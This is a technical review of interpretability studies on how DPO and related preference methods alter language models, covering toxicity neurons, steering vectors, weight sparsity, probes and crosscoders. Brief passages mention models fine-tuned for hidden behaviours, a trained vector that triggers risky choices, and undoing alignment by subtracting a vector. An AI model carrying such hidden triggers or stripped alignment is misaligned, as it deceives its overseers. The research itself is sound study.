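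They took the neurons whose contribution fell and sorted them into four groups by whether the value vector pointed along t or against it, and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The example below uses invented numbers and keeps the value vectors fixed.

| Group | v · t | Activation before → after | Toxic contribution before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
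| Toxic, negative | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.4 | −1.0 → −1.2 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −0.5 | −0.14 → −0.10 | 0.07 → 0.05 |

Only the "toxic, positive" group matches the original explanation, in which neurons that promote toxic words become less active. Neurons in the "anti-toxic, negative" group would suppress toxicity if their activations were positive, but their activations are slightly negative, so they add a little toxicity. Moving these activations closer to zero removes some of that toxicity.

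The table below gives each group's share of the neurons whose toxic contribution fell.

| Group | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Toxic, negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Anti-toxic, positive | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Anti-toxic, negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

GPT-2 looks different because 87% of its neurons have negative average activations, compared with about half in the other models. The larger models use gated MLPs, in which the activation is the product σ(k · x)(w · x), where k and w are learned vectors. The factor w · x can be positive or negative, which probably explains the even split. A negative activation in these models therefore need not be close to zero, so the description of many neurons as nearly inactive fits GPT-2 better than the larger models.

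### Patching all four groups

Yang and colleagues then patched the groups one after another. They scored toxicity with the Detoxify classifier rather than Perspective API, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for GPT-2.

| Neurons given their post-DPO activations | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
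| 256 most toxic | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| … and anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| … and toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did. In Llama and Gemma, it achieved about 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction. The study's appendix gives Mistral's toxicity score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but patching gave a lower score than either.

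The patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. The patch damaged ordinary text somewhat more than DPO by one measure, reducing GPT-2's overlap with real Wikipedia continuations from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195. But DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, more than doubling its perplexity, while the patch left it unchanged.

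These results are strong evidence that the combined effect of many neurons matters, but the four groups themselves are less informative. They cover every neuron whose toxic contribution fell, because any such neuron points along or against t and has a positive or negative activation. The direction in which each group's activations move also follows from the definition. If a value vector points along t and barely changes, its toxic contribution can fall only if its activation falls.

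The changes in activation had almost no correlation with how toxic a neuron's value vector was (at most 0.004 in any model), and Yang and colleagues describe them as largely random. DPO does not seem to consistently turn toxic neurons down and anti-toxic ones up. Overall, the changes lean only slightly towards lower toxicity, but across 100,000 or more neurons that can be enough to make the model's output less toxic.

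The patching effects also don't simply add up. In Mistral, the "toxic, positive" group contains about 70,000 neurons, yet patching it lowered toxicity by only 0.005, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it by 0.052. A group's apparent importance depends on which other neurons have changed, so its percentage isn't a fixed share of the mechanism. The patches use averages over all prompts, so they miss any change in how a neuron responds to a particular prompt.

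Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without preference training. They sorted neurons by the direction of their value vectors and the sign of their activations, chose 55% of each group, and changed those activations by 1% in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The resulting toxicity scores were 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which matched or beat DPO in every case. Overlap with real Wikipedia text fell in all four models, most in Llama (from 0.225 to 0.196). Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to lower toxicity this much, though DPO could still rely on a somewhat different combination of them.

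### Localised or spread out

Other research suggests that the important changes are less evenly spread than this. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with SFT and then DPO on pairs of responses that differed in harmlessness. They ran each model on the same text before and after DPO and ranked its neurons by how much their activations differed. Copying the DPO model's activations for the top 20,000 neurons into the SFT model as it generated each token recovered over 90% of DPO's safety performance. These were between 2.9% and 5.7% of each model's neurons. Random neurons from the same layers had no such effect, and repeating the training with different random seeds produced almost the same set of top neurons.

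The training method could only rescale MLP activations, so DPO could not lower harm through the attention heads or by changing value vectors. This may have made the effect look more concentrated. Harmlessness also covers much more than swearing. Still, the result fits Yang and colleagues' findings better than it first appears to. Twenty thousand neurons are a small part of a model but almost 80 times as many as the 256 toxic ones. Chen and colleagues selected the 20,000 by how much they changed, not by which tokens they promoted. The highest-ranked ones in Llama-2 promoted tokens such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets.

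Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, reuse the original toxicity pairs with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. In a sample toxic continuation, DPO changed GPT-2's internal states slightly across many tokens and layers, instead of concentrating on the toxic words. But across all the toxic continuations, activations changed most in neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly along or against the toxicity direction, and least in neurons with no particular relation to toxicity.

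This is consistent with the near-zero correlation in the four-model study, which relates alignment to the direction of the change, whereas Sepahvand and colleagues measured only its size. The most toxic neurons can each change a lot while most of the total effect comes from the far larger number of neurons that change a little. On this reading, DPO's effect is spread unevenly across many neurons.

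Yang and colleagues also object to the original account because labelling neurons "toxic" assumes that each one has a single meaning, which research on superposition had called into question. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Shone and Dunlap have found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, each with a readable connection to the fact. Toxicity may work in the same way. The patching results don't depend on whether each neuron has a single meaning, because they measure the chosen neurons' effect on the output.

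The studies largely agree on what DPO leaves in place. In all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, value vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their values before DPO. Shone and Dunlap studied models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. "Bypass" is therefore a fair description if it refers to the whole network. DPO keeps the model's toxic vocabulary but changes how thousands of neurons combine, so that their total contribution shifts away from toxicity.

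### Why the weights moved so little

Lee and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty explains the tiny, scattered weight changes, although the DPO loss contains this penalty only indirectly. Yang and colleagues also favour this explanation. They added a separate KL term to their training and adjusted it for each model to preserve fluency. Neither study trained a model without the penalty to see whether the weights would change more.

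Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, offer evidence against it. They counted how many parameters changed by more than 0.00001. In the Tülu 3 models, DPO left 81.4% of parameters unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion, with the changes spread over nearly all layers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, barely affected the share of unchanged parameters, which was 68.8% without the penalty and 69.8% with it. SimPO, which has no reference model, left 86.5% unchanged.

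The training data mattered much more. When DPO used text unlike the model's own output, only about 7% of parameters stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a model needs little adjustment when it trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. The toxicity experiment in GPT-2 fits this explanation, since GPT-2 generated every chosen answer. However, counting changed parameters doesn't measure how far they moved. With a threshold of 0.00001, most weights could be counted as unchanged even if every weight had moved slightly, as in GPT-2.

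The learning rate may be a simpler explanation for the small weight changes. Lee and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁶ and trained on 6,000 pairs in groups of four, which gives about 1,500 updates. Their optimiser typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each update, so even if every update had gone in the same direction, a weight would have moved by only about 0.0015. The small changes therefore came partly from the training settings, though they were still enough to halve the toxicity score. Yang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher and still found little change in the value vectors.

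### Toxicity as more than one direction

All of these measurements treat toxicity as a single direction, which oversimplifies it even in GPT-2. When Lee and colleagues broke their 128 toxic vectors down into the main directions they shared, the first three promoted different kinds of words, including insults and sexual terms. Yang and colleagues tried to sort GPT-2's neurons using three such directions instead of one. About 75% of the value vectors pointed along at least one direction and against another, and a similar share became less toxic along one but more toxic along another. The four-group scheme no longer worked because a neuron could belong to different groups for different kinds of toxicity.

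The largest model in either study has 8 billion parameters, and both studies used the same artificial pairs. Yang and colleagues expect similar groups to appear when DPO separates facts from misinformation, but they did not test this. We would learn little from finding these groups, because any single direction divides neurons in the same four ways. A better test would be to patch the groups and check whether the model answers more accurately on questions where it used to repeat a popular myth.

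## Whether DPO amounts to adding one direction

In GPT-2, DPO shifted the residual stream in much the same way on every prompt, even though the shift came from small changes to thousands of neurons. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO generally works by adding such a uniform shift. If so, anyone who can edit the activations could undo the training by subtracting one vector, and training on factual pairs would not change the model's knowledge.

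Their argument has four steps:

1. The gap between the log-probabilities of two possible next tokens is a linear function of the model's final hidden state.
2. The DPO loss therefore pushes that state along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors.
3. These pushes have roughly the same direction on every prompt.
4. DPO therefore adds one vector to the activations, which changes the model's behaviour but not its beliefs.

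### The algebra for one token

The final hidden state h is the vector that the model has computed by the end of its last layer. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector e(y), and the token's score is h · e(y). The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(y|x) = exp(h · e(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(h · e) over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log π(y|x) = h · e(y) − log Z. Two tokens that compete for the same position share the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract:

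log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · v

v = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) write out this derivation and note that it relies only on the form of the softmax, so it holds for any model with a softmax, however it was trained.

Suppose h = (2, 1) and the output vectors are (0.5, 1) for "Canberra" and (1, 0.7) for "Sydney". The scores are 2 and 2.7, and v is (−0.5, 0.3). The gap h · v is −0.7, so the odds of "Canberra" to "Sydney" are about 0.5, as in the earlier example.

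For one-token answers, the DPO margin is m = β(h · v − c), where c is the same gap under the reference model. Differentiating the loss −log σ(m) with respect to h gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) v

Training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient. If it could move h freely, it would move h along v, and the rest of the expression would affect only the step size. Adding v once takes h to (1.5, 1.3), which raises the odds of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.70.

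### The test on Llama-2-7B

Raina and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-2-7B on ranked answers from OASST1, an open collection of conversations, and from Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set β = 1 and kept the token embeddings fixed. For each held-out prompt, they recorded the final hidden state before and after DPO, then averaged the differences across prompts to get a vector v⋆. For most prompts, the shift had a cosine similarity to v⋆ between 0.92 and 0.96.

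They also used singular value decomposition to break the shifts down into perpendicular directions ordered by size. The second direction's singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first's. The first direction became dominant in the upper layers, from about layer 22 on.

Subtracting λv⋆ from the trained model's hidden states made its answers steadily worse by every preference measure. At λ ≈ 1, the model behaved almost as it had before DPO. Raina and colleagues also did the reverse, adding λv to the original model's hidden states. Up to a moderate λ, this made the model's answers less toxic and raised the grades another language model gave them. At higher λ, the answers drifted away from the reference texts.

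The cosines are good evidence of a large common shift in this model, but the two interventions add less evidence than they seem to. Only the output vectors come after the final hidden state, so restoring that state restores the original output, whatever training did to the rest of the network. If every prompt's shift were exactly v⋆, subtracting v⋆ would have to restore the original outputs, so the subtraction experiment mostly confirms what the cosines already showed.

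The identity guarantees that adding v also favours the preferred token in any model, with or without DPO. The vector in this experiment is the difference between output vectors, whereas the one in the subtraction experiment is the average shift. Raina and colleagues use v⋆ for both but do not report their cosine similarity, which would show how well the algebra predicts the shift.

A third experiment computed the DPO gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients all pointed the same way. This must be true for a single pair of tokens, because v does not depend on h. The experiment does not test whether the gradients for different prompts point the same way.

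*YaPO* (2026) describes an existing method, BiPO, that trains a steering vector directly with a DPO-style loss. One vector can therefore encode a preference. But BiPO freezes the model's weights and trains only the vector, while ordinary DPO can change every weight, so its effect need not amount to adding a single vector.

### Different pairs give different directions

The vector v depends on which two tokens the pair contrasts. As Jafari and colleagues point out, the identity alone does not imply a common direction when the tokens vary. Suppose another pair has "Paris" as the preferred token and "Lyon" as the rejected one, and the difference between their output vectors is (0.3, 0.5). This is at right angles to (−0.5, 0.3), so pushing h towards "Canberra" does not change the odds of "Paris" to "Lyon".

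A common direction is more plausible when the preference pairs contrast similar things. If most pairs prefer an answer that starts with "Sorry" to one that starts with "Sure", their pushes are nearly identical and add up. Pairs that correct separate facts contrast different names, dates and places, so their pushes are much less likely to align. Llama-2-7B's training data covered helpfulness and harmlessness, so its pushes would probably align more than those from factual corrections.

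Jafari and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used the DPO loss to train small changes to the attention weights of six models. For each of 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in activations with an ordinary steering vector for that concept. The two matched more closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as framing an argument differently. They acknowledge that a poor match doesn't rule out some other fixed direction for the same concept.

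The identity also covers only one position in an answer, the point where the two answers first differ. After that, each answer has its own context, its own hidden states and its own Z, so nothing cancels. For a later token y in the chosen answer, the DPO loss pushes the hidden state along

e(y) − Σ π(w) e(w)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The push is towards the output vector of the token that actually comes next and away from the average output vector, weighted by probability. In an answer of 500 tokens, almost all the pushes have this form.

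At each token, SFT and pretraining push the hidden state in the same direction as DPO does on the preferred response, because they also raise the log-probability of the next token. For any loss computed from the scores, the gradient with respect to the hidden state is a weighted sum of output vectors. This algebra therefore doesn't prove that DPO is unable to change what a model believes, because it also applies to pretraining, where the model learned its facts.

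### From hidden states to weights

Training doesn't move hidden states directly. It changes weights, and the same weights produce the hidden states for every prompt. Let J(x) be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the final hidden state for prompt x. After one small gradient step of size η on a one-token pair at x, the hidden state at another prompt x′ changes by approximately

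η β σ(−m) J(x′) J(x)ᵀ v

The matrix J(x′)J(x)ᵀ depends on both prompts. It can preserve v, change its direction or shrink it almost to zero. Whether the shifts agree therefore depends on the network and the data, and has to be measured.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same kind of approximation to describe a whole training run. Each preference pair i has its own direction in the space of weights:

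Φᵢ = β(∇log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − ∇log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ))

Here Φᵢ is the gradient for pair i with respect to the model's parameters, taken at the start of training. The total change in the parameters is then Σ AᵢΦᵢ, where Aᵢ is the sum of the pair's weight σ(−mᵢ) over the run. The hardest pairs keep a high weight longest, so they come to dominate the sum.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12% of the total Aᵢ after one pass through the data and 52% after three. In a single-pass recipe such as OLMo-3's, most pairs would therefore contribute about equally, and the final update would be a sum of many different directions, with no small group dominating.

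The individual Φᵢ seem to be sparse. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative Φᵢ were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20% for the SFT gradient. Sasaki and Sato attribute this to the tokens the two answers share, whose gradients largely cancel. They acknowledge that the effect may disappear when the answers overlap little. Scale may also account for part of the difference, because Φᵢ, unlike the SFT gradient, includes the factor β, which is usually below 1.

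Another of their comparisons doesn't depend on scale. They averaged GPT-2-medium's gradients over helpfulness pairs and over harmlessness pairs, then took the largest 1% of entries in each average. The two groups shared 11% of their combined entries for DPO, compared with 49% for SFT. So DPO training for helpfulness and for harmlessness acts mainly on different weights. Changes to different weights can still move the activations in similar directions, so this is only weak evidence against a common vector.

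A sparse update can still have high rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so an update that could only add multiples of one vector would have rank 1. A large matrix with non-zero entries all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else is sparse but has full rank. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left most weights unchanged, yet the update matrices had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

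Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a common 16-bit format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. In reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that over 99.4% of the full-precision weights changed, while fewer than 1% of their 16-bit copies did. Neither study covers DPO, but rounding could hide changes there too, because DPO also makes small updates and Mukherjee and colleagues compared 16-bit weights.

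### How scattered changes add up to one shift

A full-rank change in the weights can still shift the activations in nearly the same direction on every prompt. Suppose a layer's inputs on three prompts are (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), and training changes its weights so that it adds a tenth of its input to its output. This change has full rank because it acts on both coordinates independently. But the three shifts are (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), and each has a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to their average, because the inputs share the same large first coordinate.

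The same thing can happen across neurons. Suppose training changes 10,000 neurons, and each now adds 0.001 along one common direction on every prompt. Each also adds a vector of length 0.036 whose direction varies unpredictably with the prompt. The common parts add up to 10. The varying parts mostly cancel, leaving a vector with a length of about √10,000 × 0.036 = 3.6. The total shift has a cosine similarity to the common direction of

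10 / √(10² + 3.6²) ≈ 0.94

which is within the range for Llama-2-7B. For each neuron, however, the varying part is 36 times as large as the common part, so looking at any one of them would hardly reveal the direction. The toxicity results fit this picture, since DPO made only slightly more than half of the neurons less toxic.

A cosine of 0.94 also allows for prompt-specific changes. The part of the shift at right angles to v⋆ is about a third as long as the whole shift. The second singular value is so small that this remainder can't lie mainly along one other direction. If the shifts are all about equally long, it must be spread over roughly ten directions or more.

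Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the part that varies with the prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a formula that predicts each activation after training from the activation before it:

after ≈ W × before + b

The vector b is the same for every prompt, and W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes the changes that depend on the prompt. Pan and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for most of W − I. The number was small compared with the number of dimensions in the activations, but it was still rising at the last layer. This is compatible with the Llama-2-7B results, where the high cosines may mostly reflect a large b.

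### Four components at one layer

Chaudhury (*Alignment Is Localized*, 2025) makes a similar case for a few directions in the middle of a network. He compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Copying one layer's activations from the Instruct model into the base model raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, mainly when the copied layer was a middle one.

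At layer 9, the full copy increased this gap by 160.3 on average. A reconstruction from only four main components, which Chaudhury says explain about 15% of the variance, increased it by 161.6. The table with these results lists a variance ratio of 0.986, which doesn't obviously match the 15% figure. Copying random noise had almost no effect.

The four components came from the Instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the two models. They may therefore mostly reflect what those activations share across prompts, like the 10 in the earlier example, and the base model may already have much of that. A better test would reconstruct only the difference and add it to the base model.

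Two other results make it doubtful that the preference depends on one layer. Copying the base model's activations at that layer into the Instruct model changed little, so the Instruct model could still favour the chosen answers without its own activations there. Chaudhury also regressed the gain on how far each layer's activations had moved. The regression selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient (−0.18), so larger movements there went with smaller gains.

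It is also unclear how much we can learn about DPO from the experiment. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure. Comparing this model with the base model measures the effect of all of Meta's post-training.

### What one vector can teach

Raina and colleagues list TruthfulQA among their measures but report no score for it. They also didn't test whether the trained model applies a fact in new tasks or holds to it when challenged, which are two of the tests Slocum and colleagues use for belief. We can't tell from the cosines alone whether DPO changes what a model believes. It may well leave most beliefs unchanged. Pandey's probe for truth hardly changed when DPO made models less willing to agree with false claims.

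A constant vector at the last layer would be of limited use for teaching facts, because it would multiply the odds of "Canberra" to "Sydney" by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and Canberra as its largest city. A vector that corrects the first error would make the second one worse. Raina and colleagues allow the size of the shift to vary with the prompt, but that doesn't help unless the sign varies too. Cosines this high suggest that the sign stays the same. Correcting both errors requires the part of the shift that depends on the prompt.

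One vector can do much more at an earlier layer, because later layers still process it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary fine-tuning, without DPO, on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one task, the training text gave only the distances and directions from other cities to a place called, for example, "City 12345". They then tested whether the model could name the real city and answer other questions about it.

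Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to a single layer. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The vectors this addition contributed lay almost along one line, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single vector directly and added it wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA on the city task.

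The vector probably linked the code name to knowledge the model already had about the city. The link was new, and the model could use it to answer questions that were not in the training text. Judged by whether the model can apply a fact in new tasks, this looks like a change in belief, even though it consists of one added vector.

The effect of a fixed vector can depend on the prompt. In another task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector to the last token every time, and the model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. The attention heads apparently responded differently to the vector when the trigger was present.

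## Six preference methods compared inside three models

Comparing one model before and after DPO can't separate the effects of DPO from those of preference training in general. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to the same three models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Four (DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO) learn from a fixed dataset. The other two, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), are forms of reinforcement learning. PPO is the traditional algorithm for learning from human feedback, and GRPO compares each answer with the average of several answers to the same prompt.

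The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what one more round of training adds. Sinha and colleagues trained small LoRA additions to the attention weights and did not change the MLP weights. Any change in an MLP neuron's activation therefore had to come from a change in its input, as in the "bypass" account of toxicity in GPT-2.

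### Reading a preference from activations

To test how easily one can read a preference from a model, Sinha and colleagues ran it on a prompt with the chosen answer and again with the rejected one. They saved the residual stream at the last token each time and subtracted:

Δ = x⁺ − x⁻

The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic. A linear probe then learns a vector w and picks the first answer as the better one if w · Δ is positive. For example, if the chosen answer gives (3, 1) and the rejected one (1, 2), Δ is (2, −1). With w = (1, 1), w · Δ is 1, so the probe picks correctly. Every pair also appears in reverse, as −Δ with the opposite label, so the probe can't succeed by always picking the same position.

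According to the study's appendix, the activations come from the last token of the prompt. This can't be literally true, because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token would be the same whichever answer followed.

The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, then the score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-5.4-mini graded out of 10.

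| Further training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% / 6.33 | 89.0% / 7.35 | 76.6% / 4.84 |
| DPO | 80.3% / 6.45 | 84.7% / 7.39 | 76.7% / 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6% / 2.12 | 85.4% / 5.41 | 76.9% / 4.70 |
| PPO | 84.7% / 6.23 | 89.0% / 7.37 | 76.6% / 4.94 |
| SimPO | 84.6% / 6.62 | 89.1% / 7.33 | 76.6% / 4.59 |
| GRPO | 94.6% / 6.36 | 94.8% / 7.35 | 81.8% / 4.69 |
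| KTO | 95.8% / 6.31 | 97.0% / 7.28 | 92.2% / 4.70 |

DPO and ORPO made the preference harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. KTO and GRPO made it easier in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing.

The benchmark scores don't follow this pattern. KTO raised the probe's accuracy in Llama by 11 points without improving the model's answers. DPO lowered the accuracy by four points, and the answers improved slightly, if at all. MT-Bench averages the scores of 80 answers per model, and DPO's gain amounts to a total of about ten points across those answers in Llama and about three in Qwen. The most convincing comparison is in Qwen, where the probe was about equally accurate after DPO and ORPO, but the DPO model scored 7.39 and the ORPO model 5.41.

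Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found a similar gap within a single model. When asked to judge pairs of answers from Nectar, another preference dataset, Qwen3-0.6B picked the better one 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. A probe on its activations, trained on 500 labelled pairs, reached 75.3%. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was preferred that the model's own judgements didn't reflect.

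A less accurate probe doesn't mean that a model writes worse answers, because the probe is run on finished answers, while DPO changes how likely the model is to write them.

### Sorting features with a crosscoder

To see how the internal features had changed, Sinha and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two models' activations on the same text. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates them as

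original ≈ Σ fⱼ bⱼ

trained ≈ Σ fⱼ aⱼ

where fⱼ is how active feature j is on the text, and bⱼ and aⱼ are the feature's vectors in the original and the trained model. Two numbers describe what happened to each feature: the angle between its vectors, and the trained model's share of their combined length,

ρ = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

The table shows four invented features.

| Feature | b | a | ρ | Angle |
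|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.50 | 0° |
| Rotated | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 0.50 | 90° |
| Weakened | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 0.44 | 0° |
| New | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 1.00 | none |

Most features were shared after every method. Sinha and colleagues report more rotation after DPO and more weakening after ORPO, and they attribute the probe's lower accuracy to these changes. After KTO, they found many shared features along with new ones that seemed to help the probe.

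Rotation alone can't explain DPO's result, because each model had its own newly trained probe. If DPO had only rotated every activation by 90 degrees, the new probe's vector could have rotated in the same way, leaving its accuracy unchanged. The accuracy falls only if the preference signal shrinks or becomes harder to separate from other differences between the answers.

Crosscoders can also make features that were already in the original model look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to a common training penalty, which increases with the lengths of each active feature's two vectors. If a concept is weak in the original model, the crosscoder can lower its loss by shrinking b to zero, even though this adds a small error. It can also reconstruct the concept in the original model from a combination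 of other features. In both cases, the concept appears to exist only in the trained model.

Minder and colleagues largely solved the problem by removing the penalty and keeping only the most active features in each batch of text. In Gemma 2 2B, they found features specific to the chat version that responded to false information, personal questions and various reasons to refuse. The feature for false information suggests that post-training can add concepts related to truth, although this comparison covers all of the model's chat training, not just a preference stage.

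Sinha and colleagues also keep only the most active features, but their thresholds are hard to defend. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counts as specific to the trained model if ρ is above 0.5, so its vector only has to be slightly longer there than in the original. Minder and colleagues require it to be at least five times as long. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder features were dead by the end of training. If the counts include these dead features, the untrained vectors could look like shared features that had rotated. Four of the six Llama crosscoders explained less of the activations than the study's own standard requires. Those for PPO and SimPO missed it narrowly, and those for KTO and ORPO by more.

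The weakening after ORPO has some separate support. Sinha and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each original model and followed one highly active feature, which became much weaker after ORPO in Llama and Qwen. But some part of their description must be wrong, because they say the SAE has 4,096 features and give the features they followed the numbers 15,132 and 6,910.

### Differences between the training runs

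The methods also differed in their settings and data. ORPO used a learning rate ten times DPO's, which may have contributed to its collapse in Llama. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the models' geometry because they hardly changed the models. In Llama, the length of the probe's vector was 24.86 before training, 24.77 after PPO and 24.75 after SimPO, compared with 14.32 after DPO.

KTO doesn't train on pairs, so it used its own version of the dataset. Each method's probe used pairs from the "corresponding" version. If KTO's probe therefore had different pairs, some of its high accuracy may come from easier test data. This is less of a concern for GRPO, which shared a dataset with PPO. If their probes also used the same pairs, the data alone can't explain why GRPO improved on the original model and PPO didn't.

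DPO and SimPO make the fairest comparison because they used the same dataset and learning rate. In both Llama and Qwen, the probe was about four points less accurate after DPO than after SimPO. This counts against the study's explanation that training directly on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities damages the preference signal, because SimPO also trains on that difference. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's success to a heavier penalty on bad answers, but their settings give good and bad answers equal weight.

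Other evidence suggests that preference training usually affects this kind of probe less. Galatolo and Beloucif compared pretrained and preference-trained versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and found that probe accuracy was mostly similar. The dataset mattered more. Probes peaked above 75% on Nectar but levelled off at around 60% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

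They did find a large change with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for chosen and rejected answers were clearly different in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, but much closer together after SFT and preference training. Post-training may therefore make some groups' preferences harder to read from the activations while sharpening the ones it was meant to teach.

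### Style features and honesty features

A probe can separate good answers from bad ones by detecting something other than quality, such as bullet points. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which concepts preference training relies on. They froze the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and trained an adapter that could only turn sparse autoencoder (SAE) features up or down at one layer. They trained it on the UltraFeedback preference dataset with the SimPO loss.

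A language model sorted the features into categories using short descriptions. "Style" covered formatting, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. The first two rows of the table give each category's share of the active features before and after training, calculated from the reported changes. The other rows show the loss when Ferrao and colleagues cancelled the adapter's changes to one category.

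| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of style features | 19.4% → 49.5% | 11.7% → 41.7% |
| Share of alignment features | 22.8% → 12.9% | 19.2% → 8.8% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Style features were two and a half times as common after training in the 2B model and three and a half times as common in the 9B model. In the 2B model, cancelling the changes to style features raised the loss per feature about 37 times as much as doing the same for alignment features. In the 9B model, it raised the loss per feature nearly six times as much.

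This is good evidence that one can fit UltraFeedback's preferences largely through style, but weaker evidence that ordinary DPO does so. The adapter acted on only one layer, and the SimPO loss has no reference model to limit how far training could move the model. The adapter also badly damaged the models' answers. The 9B model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate on general instructions fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. In addition, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with human ones.

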